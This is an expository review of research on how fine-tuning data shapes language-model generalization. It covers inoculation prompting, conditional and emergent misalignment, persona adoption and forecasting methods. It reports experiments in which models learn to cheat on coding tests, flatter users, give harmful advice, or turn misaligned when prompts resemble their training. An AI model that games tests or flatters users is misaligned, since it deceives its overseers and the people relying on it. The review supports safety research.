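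### Old names for birds

Harmless fine-tuning data can have unexpectedly broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the assistant answers with a 19th-century name no longer in use. The model then behaved in other contexts as though it were living in the 19th century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states.

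Betley and colleagues explain this with three kinds of assistant that the model could become:

- *M*, the modern assistant that it was before.
- *H*, an assistant for whom it is the 19th century.
- *B*, an assistant for whom it is the 19th century only when the question is about birds.

The data, *D*, are so unlikely under *M* that they rule it out. If a modern assistant gave an archaic name once in every 100 answers, the chance of 208 in a row would be 10⁻⁴¹⁶. But *H* and *B* give the same answers to questions about birds, so their likelihoods are equal and only their priors can make one more probable than the other.

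Betley and colleagues suggest two reasons why the prior would favor *H*. First, *B* may be more complex in a way that fine-tuning penalizes, as the narrow solution was for bad medical advice. Nobody had measured this for the bird data, but one could compare parameter norms in the same way. Second, pretraining contains many texts by people from the 19th century and presumably none by people who write as if they were in the 19th century only when they name birds. A short fine-tuning run on 208 examples probably reuses what the model can already represent.

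This explanation came after the experiment, and Betley and colleagues say it would not have let them predict the result. Every training prompt was a request to name a bird, so a rule limited to birds would also have been easy to learn. If the model had learned that rule, someone could have explained that result just as well by giving *B* the higher prior. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure the prior separately, for instance through parameter norms, or change it with documents, as Li and colleagues did. Other researchers have tried to forecast such effects from the data, though mainly for emergent misalignment.

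### Instructions that account for the behavior

If an adult presses a lamp with their head while their hands are full, the action is weaker evidence that using the head matters. Context can similarly change what a model learns from bad behavior. In one version of the data from the original study of insecure code, the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, and models trained on that version seemed to stay aligned on other subjects.

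*Inoculation prompting* uses this deliberately: during fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes it when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 normally used Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model stopped writing in capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

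The same technique greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on each of three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task) and unpopular tastes in art and music. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein reported a drop in misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. Without the instruction, the models still wrote insecure code or showed whichever other behavior was in their training data, so they had mostly learned the narrow reading.

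The third dataset contained only harmless answers, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet it also caused some misalignment in models trained without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such answers as signs of bad intent and that the instruction accounts for the intent. The instruction's meaning seems to matter, since one stating that the code often has a subtle error worked, while a similarly worded one that mentioned no error did not.

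In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples kept the model from learning to speak Spanish in general, about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish did. Adding "You are Alice" did less to keep it from learning to use capitals in general. An instruction can therefore work through an association the model learned earlier, but not always reliably.

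In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Their data resembled the film and restaurant prompt. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0 to 2. The test reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance did badly. When the training instructions told the model to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, it relied less on ambiance when tested without that instruction. With the best instruction, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost to the misleading pattern. The researchers also reduced cheating on coding problems, agreement with users' mistakes, and toxic replies.

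Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction tends to work better the more strongly it produces the unwanted behavior before fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. This pattern was no help in a fifth, because none of the instructions got that model to cheat before fine-tuning. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

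### The explaining-away formula

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the idea mathematically. Let π₀(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to input *x* before training. Suppose training maximizes a reward *r* with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy is then

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

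The reward usually reflects several properties at once, such as helpfulness and politeness. If these are independent, and *cᵢ*(*x*, *y*) measures how well an answer shows property *i*, the formula becomes

$$\log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x),$$

where *K*(*x*) does not depend on the answer. Each property that the reward happens to favor adds a term, whether or not the developer wanted it. Let *u* be an unwanted property and *P_u* an instruction that asks for it. The instruction explains the property away if

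$$\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, P_u)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \approx c_u(x,y)^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the factor by which the instruction alone multiplies the probability of the answer. Taking logarithms turns the right side into a multiple of the term for *u*, and λ sets its size. When training includes the instruction, the original model already supplies that amount, so training only has to supply the rest. If λ equals 1/β, the model has nothing left to learn about *u*.

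Suppose a model answers in Spanish 0.1% of the time without an instruction to do so and 95% of the time with one. Training it to always answer in Spanish has to raise the log probability of Spanish by 6.9 without the instruction but by only 0.05 with it. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that training with an instruction that strongly produces a behavior tends to keep the model from learning to show that behavior without the instruction.

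To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues changed 5% of a model's training data to teach it traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness. Inoculation prompting reduced these traits, and so did subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. But the formula describes what the model has to learn while the instruction is present. It doesn't guarantee that the behavior will disappear once the instruction is gone, or that other text in a prompt won't bring it back.

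### Misalignment that depends on context

Other prompts can bring the misalignment back. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models could become misaligned again when the prompt said "You write secure code". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Conditional misalignment* and found that prompts with the same form as the training instruction could trigger misalignment, even if they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. Inoculated models were less misaligned if they were trained on answers they had written themselves or on answers that included reasoning, but some misalignment remained. GPT-4.1 had seemed aligned after training on the educational version of the insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers when prompts mentioned educational purposes.

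Adding good examples can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary, helpful conversations. On the standard questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python text, 25% were. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. These models also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code.

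One experiment used recipes as training data. In one version of the data, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest contained no fish and were harmless. The next table shows what three readings of this data predict.

| Reading | Fish recipes | Other recipes | Bored on a fishing trip | Bored on a road trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison fish recipes | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
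| Behave badly when fish or the sea come up | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| Behave badly everywhere | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

The harmless recipes rule out the third reading but fit both of the first two. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests with the message about a fishing trip and 0% with the one about a road trip. It mostly followed the first reading, with some influence from the second. The harmless recipes had therefore removed one broad reading but left a somewhat narrower one, which a test that doesn't mention fish would miss.

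### Using documents to inoculate a model

An inoculation prompt has to be present during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether documents a model reads beforehand could have the same effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model could earn the reward only by cheating. It learned to cheat almost every time and became more misaligned in other situations. With an inoculation prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model cheated just as much but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

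Jose and Stastny then replaced the instruction with training on about 56,000 documents before the reinforcement learning. The documents presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to adopt this view, defending it in debates and rating its own cheating more favorably. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. Part of the increase on one of the tests was present before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained significant without that test.

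A second set of documents did steer what the model learned. They described AI systems that cheat as also preferring to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not seem to make. The model trained on these documents judged actions this way more often after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect on its own.

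Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association between two traits more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This fits the cheese experiment, since few models would already connect cream cheese with a set of values. The distinction is rough, because the first set of documents also tried to create a new association, between cheating and being helpful. The experiment used a single model, and more documents might have worked better. Li and colleagues succeeded with the email agents even though those models already tended to resist replacement. This does not necessarily contradict the conclusion, because their fine-tuning demonstrated the good behavior that the documents recommended, whereas Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning rewarded behavior that the model already associated with being bad.

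## Does behaviour in the prompt predict behaviour after training?

A developer can put 16 labeled reviews in a prompt and see within seconds how a model labels the next one. Fine-tuning takes longer and costs more, and a developer who finds out afterward that the model learned the wrong rule has to train it again. A cheap test that showed in advance which rule a model would learn would therefore be valuable. People who hope for such a test may have any of three claims in mind:

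1. The same examples lead a model to the same generalization whether they are in its prompt or in its training data.
2. A measurement of the model before training shows which outcomes are more likely.
3. The results of earlier training runs show what the next run will produce.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a model might label reviews by topic when they are in its prompt but by sentiment after fine-tuning on them, even though a measurement of its internal activity had correctly indicated sentiment.

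### Similarity in the prompt, rules in the weights

Dasgupta and colleagues' color and shape test can also compare learning from a prompt with learning in the weights. The learner sees the names of three objects and has to name a fourth, a green circle. Color alone explains the three names, but a rule that combines color and shape also fits them, so the green circle is a conflict item. A learner that prefers the simplest rule names it by color, while one that relies on similarity gives each of the two names about half the time.

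In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues gave small transformers a version of this test that used lists of numbers instead of objects. Half of each list represented color and the other half shape, so neither feature had an advantage at the start.

One network trained on sequences in which each object always had the same name and the rest of the sequence was irrelevant, so it had to store the names in its weights. On the missing combination, it followed the one-feature rule completely. Another network trained on sequences that each assigned new names, so it learned to look the names up in the sequence. When the test examples appeared in the sequence, it gave the two names equally often, as a learner that relies on similarity would.

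For these networks, a test in the prompt would have predicted the result of training poorly. But the two networks had been trained on different skills, and that difference mattered. When Chan and colleagues trained a network on sequences that required a rule, it also used rules for new examples in the prompt.

Language models fall between relying on rules and relying on similarity. Chan and colleagues tested a model with 70 billion weights in words, using made-up names for combinations of colors and shapes. The model favored color over shape even when both predicted the names equally well, so they measured how much more often it used a feature when that feature was the predictive one. The increase was noticeable, which indicates that the model relied partly on rules. A model with 7 billion weights showed a smaller increase, and one with a billion relied almost entirely on similarity. The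 researchers did not train the language models on the same examples, so they compared generalizing from the prompt with generalizing from training only in the small networks.

### The same examples given both ways

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a language model. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line it fell on a grid. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per label, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. The model then labelled all 10,000 possible pairs. When there are only a few examples, many different lines fit them, so much of the grid consists of conflict items.

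Accuracy rose at about the same speed with both methods, but the mistakes differed. With the examples in its prompt, the model showed two biases, especially when there were few examples. First, it tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number, so if a pair beginning with 37 was a Baz, it tended to label other pairs beginning with 37 Baz too. Second, it tended to label pairs by which of the two numbers was larger, a rule that corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. The line that best described its answers was therefore steeper than the true line when the true line was at 30 degrees, and shallower when it was at 60 degrees.

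After fine-tuning, the model also did better when the true line was at 0, 45 or 90 degrees, but its bias toward 45 degrees was weaker than when it was prompted. The model's behavior when prompted therefore roughly predicted which lines it would favor after fine-tuning. The same two biases appeared in newer Qwen and Gemma models.

A prompt can also fit rules about the order of the examples. When the labels strictly alternated, Llama-3-8B gave every new pair the same label, whatever the numbers were. An alternating list that ends in Rud continues with Baz, so the model had picked up a real pattern, but in the order of the labels rather than in the inputs. More complicated repeating orders had little or no effect. Shuffling the examples is a minimum precaution when using a prompt to predict the result of fine-tuning.

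Other comparisons also find that fine-tuning and prompting can reach similar scores in different ways. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial languages to 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights. A grammar generated each language's strings, and the models saw up to 1,024 of them in fine-tuning, or as many as fit in the prompt. Fine-tuning usually worked better on strings from the same language. On related languages with one to five changed grammar rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

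Ghosh and colleagues compared inductive biases by checking whether a model assigned low probability to the same test strings after learning from the prompt as it did after training. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the biases are similar while the model has only partly learned the language and diverge later. But the two versions may agree early on simply because neither has learned much, since after only a few examples both are still close to the original model.

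Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models often generalized more flexibly from data in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same data. Fine-tuned models could still reverse a relation when that relation was part of a larger body of knowledge. They improved fine-tuning by prompting the model to draw inferences from the data and adding those inferences to the training data. The improvement suggests that fine-tuning on the original data had not already led to the same inferences.

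Experiments on grammar come closest to the design that Si and colleagues used. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) took example sentences from earlier fine-tuning studies and put eight of them in a prompt. In one task, the model had to turn statements into questions. The examples fit two rules, "move the main auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the first auxiliary verb to the front". For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the first rule correctly moves "haven't" to the front, while the second moves "have".

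The earlier fine-tuning studies found that pretraining on large amounts of text biases models toward rules based on grammatical structure. When Mueller and colleagues tested models with prompts, most handled ordinary sentences well, but they differed greatly on conflict items, and models trained on more computer code tended to do better. These models were mostly larger and newer than those in the fine-tuning studies, so the difference in results may come from the models rather than from the way they learned.

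Mueller and colleagues also found that text-davinci-003 followed the structural rule less often than text-davinci-002, though it did at least as well on ordinary sentences. The newer model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to moving auxiliary verbs. They call this result preliminary. If it holds up, further training on something else can change a model's bias, and a prompt test would be valid only for the version tested.

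Researchers could easily run the comparison on the film and restaurant reviews. They could score an open model on the conflict items with the reviews in its prompt, then fine-tune it on the same reviews and score it again. Seeing whether a strong preference in the prompt goes with a strong preference after training would require many pairs of features. Each pair would need several training runs, since BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights sorted the same test sentences differently. The dialogues that led Gopher to generate a request for the value of 6 would also make a good test.

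### Personas from a handful of facts

Predicting broad misbehavior from a prompt would be especially useful, but researchers' results conflict. Some could not produce emergent misalignment by putting examples of narrow bad behavior in a prompt, while others report that such prompts lead to broadly misaligned answers.

A related experiment suggests that both sides could be right, each about different data. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled a prompt with facts about Adolf Hitler, written as answers in the first person. Each fact, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, was harmless on its own. They then asked the model for its name, year of birth and other identifying details. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler about half the time after six facts and nearly always after 15.

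Its answers on other subjects changed too. On five questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity up to about 90% of the time, and its alignment score fell less.

Berczi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these facts. It identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five. In this case, the model made the same broad generalization from a prompt and from fine-tuning.

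Prompts with up to 90 examples of other data (old bird names, former German names of cities, or Israeli dishes) produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on data of these kinds had changed models' behavior in earlier work by Betley and colleagues. A developer who tested the bird names in a prompt would have concluded that they were safe to train on.

Berczi and colleagues explain their results with a model that adds up evidence. Let *c* be a persona that the model could adopt. Then

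$$\log \frac{P(c)}{1 - P(c)} = b_c + \Delta_{\text{training}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the persona. It is zero when the persona has a probability of 50%. The term *b_c* is the prior, which comes from everything the model learned before the experiment. The other two terms are the evidence from fine-tuning and from the prompt.

Suppose the prior is −6, each fact in the prompt adds 1, and there is no fine-tuning. These numbers are invented to put the halfway point at six facts:

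| Facts in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 3 | −3 | 5% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 95% |
| 12 | 6 | 99.8% |

As the evidence grows steadily, the probability stays near zero, then rises sharply and levels off. Berczi and colleagues observed a curve of this shape. The idea comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which adds the refinement that each example counts for less than the one before. In its experiments, directly altering a model's internal activity shifted the curve, much as a different prior would.

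If the formula is right, a prompt and fine-tuning start from the same prior, but the same examples can contribute different amounts of evidence in each. A prompt test could fail because the prompt contains too little evidence. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on 208 bird names, more than twice as many as Berczi and colleagues put in a prompt. Fine-tuning can also go through the data repeatedly, and each pass may add more evidence.

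Berczi and colleagues prefer another explanation, that bird names and cities do not point to a persona that is well represented in the pretraining data. This explains why the prompt failed, but not why fine-tuning on the bird names succeeded. The formula can fit both results if each bird name provides much more evidence in fine-tuning than in a prompt. But nobody had measured those amounts beforehand, so the formula could not have predicted the difference.

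The formula better fits an experiment on reversing a persona. Berczi and colleagues took the versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the Hitler facts and filled the prompt with answers that an ordinary AI assistant would give. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of training, but only 14% after five. The formula implies such a difference. For example, if the assistant's answers subtract 3 from the log-odds, a persona with a probability of 71% drops to 11%, while one with a probability of 99% drops only to 83%.

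In models with one or two passes of training, the first four to eight assistant answers made the persona more likely, even though their content was evidence against it. Berczi and colleagues think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the model's training data. That is plausible, but it means that whether a piece of evidence makes the persona more or less likely can depend on what the model trained on, whereas the formula treats the contributions of prompt and training as separate. They plan to fit both contributions together, which would test whether they are additive.

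Telling a model to act badly also has a different effect from training it on bad examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts resembling the bad examples, but models told to adopt an evil persona did not. Models given such an instruction are therefore a poor substitute for models fine-tuned on insecure code. Because the persona came from an instruction rather than from examples, the result doesn't settle whether narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect as fine-tuning.

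### Measuring a bias before training

Some researchers measure how the model represents the competing features, instead of asking it to learn from a prompt. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a model will favor the feature that is easier to extract from what it already represents. To measure this, they trained a classifier on sentences labeled by a single feature and calculated how many bits it would take to communicate the labels with the classifier's help. A feature that the classifier picks up quickly needs few bits. For an intended feature *t* and a rival *s*,

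$$\text{relative extractability of } t = \frac{\text{bits needed for } s}{\text{bits needed for } t}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

They then fine-tuned models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 training sets with different pairs of features. In one set, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the rival was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Most of the training sentences had both features or neither. They varied the share of sentences with only the rival feature from none to half, and recorded the smallest share at which the model learned the intended rule almost perfectly.

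The easier the intended feature was to extract, the fewer such sentences a model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, whose design is the closest of the group to that of current language models. When the intended feature was easier to extract than its rival, the models used it even if every training sentence fit both. Lovering and colleagues therefore predicted which rule a model would choose when the training data was fully ambiguous, which few other studies have tried to do.

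The measurement requires sentences that have one feature without the other. For the reviews, a developer would need some negative film reviews or positive restaurant reviews to measure how easily the model extracts sentiment and topic. A developer who has those reviews can add them to the training data and remove the ambiguity. Training the classifier also changed the model's weights, so the measurement involves training copies of the model, though on an easier question. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability causes the preference.

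Li and colleagues measure how far a prompt is from the training data, which can be done without fine-tuning. This distance had a correlation of −0.73 with misbehavior after training. In the original models, it had almost no correlation with harmful answers (−0.07), so the later correlation reflects an effect of the training and not just which prompts invite harm.

Part of the correlation may still come from how open-ended the prompts are. For the medical, financial and sports advice, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues did not find this pattern for insecure code. The distance also only ranks prompts by how far the misbehaviour will spread to them, and does not show whether a dataset will cause misbehaviour in the first place.

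A similar measure can indicate whether a behavior will stay tied to the context in which a model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each on one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or praising users' wrong answers. They trained each model with one of 15 system prompts, which are instructions that precede the user's message. Before training, they measured how much each system prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with having no added system prompt.

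The more a training prompt changed the model's activity, the less likely the behaviour learned under it was to appear under other prompts. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is relevant to inoculation prompting, which depends on unwanted behaviour not appearing without the instruction used in training.

Zhao and colleagues also reduced the distance by training a model to answer under a playful system prompt as it would without one, which made its internal activity in the two cases more alike. When the model then learned to flatter users under the playful prompt, its behaviour under that prompt and under others differed by 6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the earlier training. Training the model to imitate other personas reduced the gap less. These results make it more likely that the distance, or something closely connected with it,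 affects how far the behaviour spreads.

Measurements taken before training leave much of a model's later behaviour unexplained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activity on individual questions to predict the fine-tuned model's alignment scores on the same questions. Their predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variance in those scores. They also found that different narrow datasets produced different patterns of misalignment, whereas the patterns would have been nearly the same if the original model determined everything. Their method had to learn from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it could not have predicted the results before fine-tuning.

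### Forecasts from earlier training runs

Expert judgment has not been a reliable alternative. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Researchers have since been able to compare many fine-tuned models, and patterns across them may improve forecasts.

One approach trains a model to forecast how it would generalize after fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model, each on a different kind of bad advice, such as advice about careers, and recorded how each copy answered questions on other subjects, such as money. They then trained the original model to give the same answers as a copy when its prompt contained only some of that copy's training examples. A model with 4 billion weights learned to do this for kinds of advice left out of this training, and its forecasts were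 better than the answers it gave to the same prompts before the training. The method failed on a model with half a billion weights.

This approach makes the prompt a better guide to fine-tuning, but only after many training runs have shown the model what fine-tuning does. The bad advice was also fairly predictable, since a person who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment could guess that reckless career advice might lead to reckless financial advice. The researchers wanted to test more surprising cases but could not reproduce any in models with up to 14 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the method could have predicted the effect of the bird names.

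A simpler approach is to look for a regular relation between how strongly a model learns a behavior and how far the behavior spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. Each training set covered one domain, such as medicine. The researchers measured how often each model showed the behavior in that domain and in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs.

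The two rates follow roughly a straight line after a transformation called the probit. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where *p* is the rate of the behavior in each domain. The transformation stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6 for some pair of domains. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. At 90% for medicine, the rate for repairs would be 41%, and at 98% it would be 59%.

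Each pair of domains had its own line, but within a pair, different models and training settings fell close to the same line. To test whether the line could predict a new model, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median share of variance explained was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. Flattery, though, appeared at about the same rate in new domains as in the training domain, so predicting the same rate everywhere would have done nearly as well.

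Some models did not fit the shared line. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 for medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A developer who relied on the shared line would have greatly overestimated how fast unsafe medical advice rose in OLMo-3-7B, though underestimating it would be more dangerous.

The forecast also needs the trained model's rate in its own domain, so a developer cannot make it before training. Once the model exists, testing it directly on repair questions is usually easy. The line is more useful for domains that are hard to test, and for showing which changes to training are likely to help. A lower learning rate or a shorter run mostly moved models down the same line, weakening the unsafe advice in the training domain as well as in new ones. Schreiber and Goldstein had the same problem when they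 cut short training on bad medical advice.

Changing which layers were trained altered the fitted line. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models that had learned the behaviour equally well in the original domain, and found that unsafe advice spread less to other domains when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. Training the last three layers instead of the first three did not reduce the spread of flattery. A line fitted to models with all layers trained would therefore overestimate how far unsafe advice spreads in a model with only its last few layers trained.
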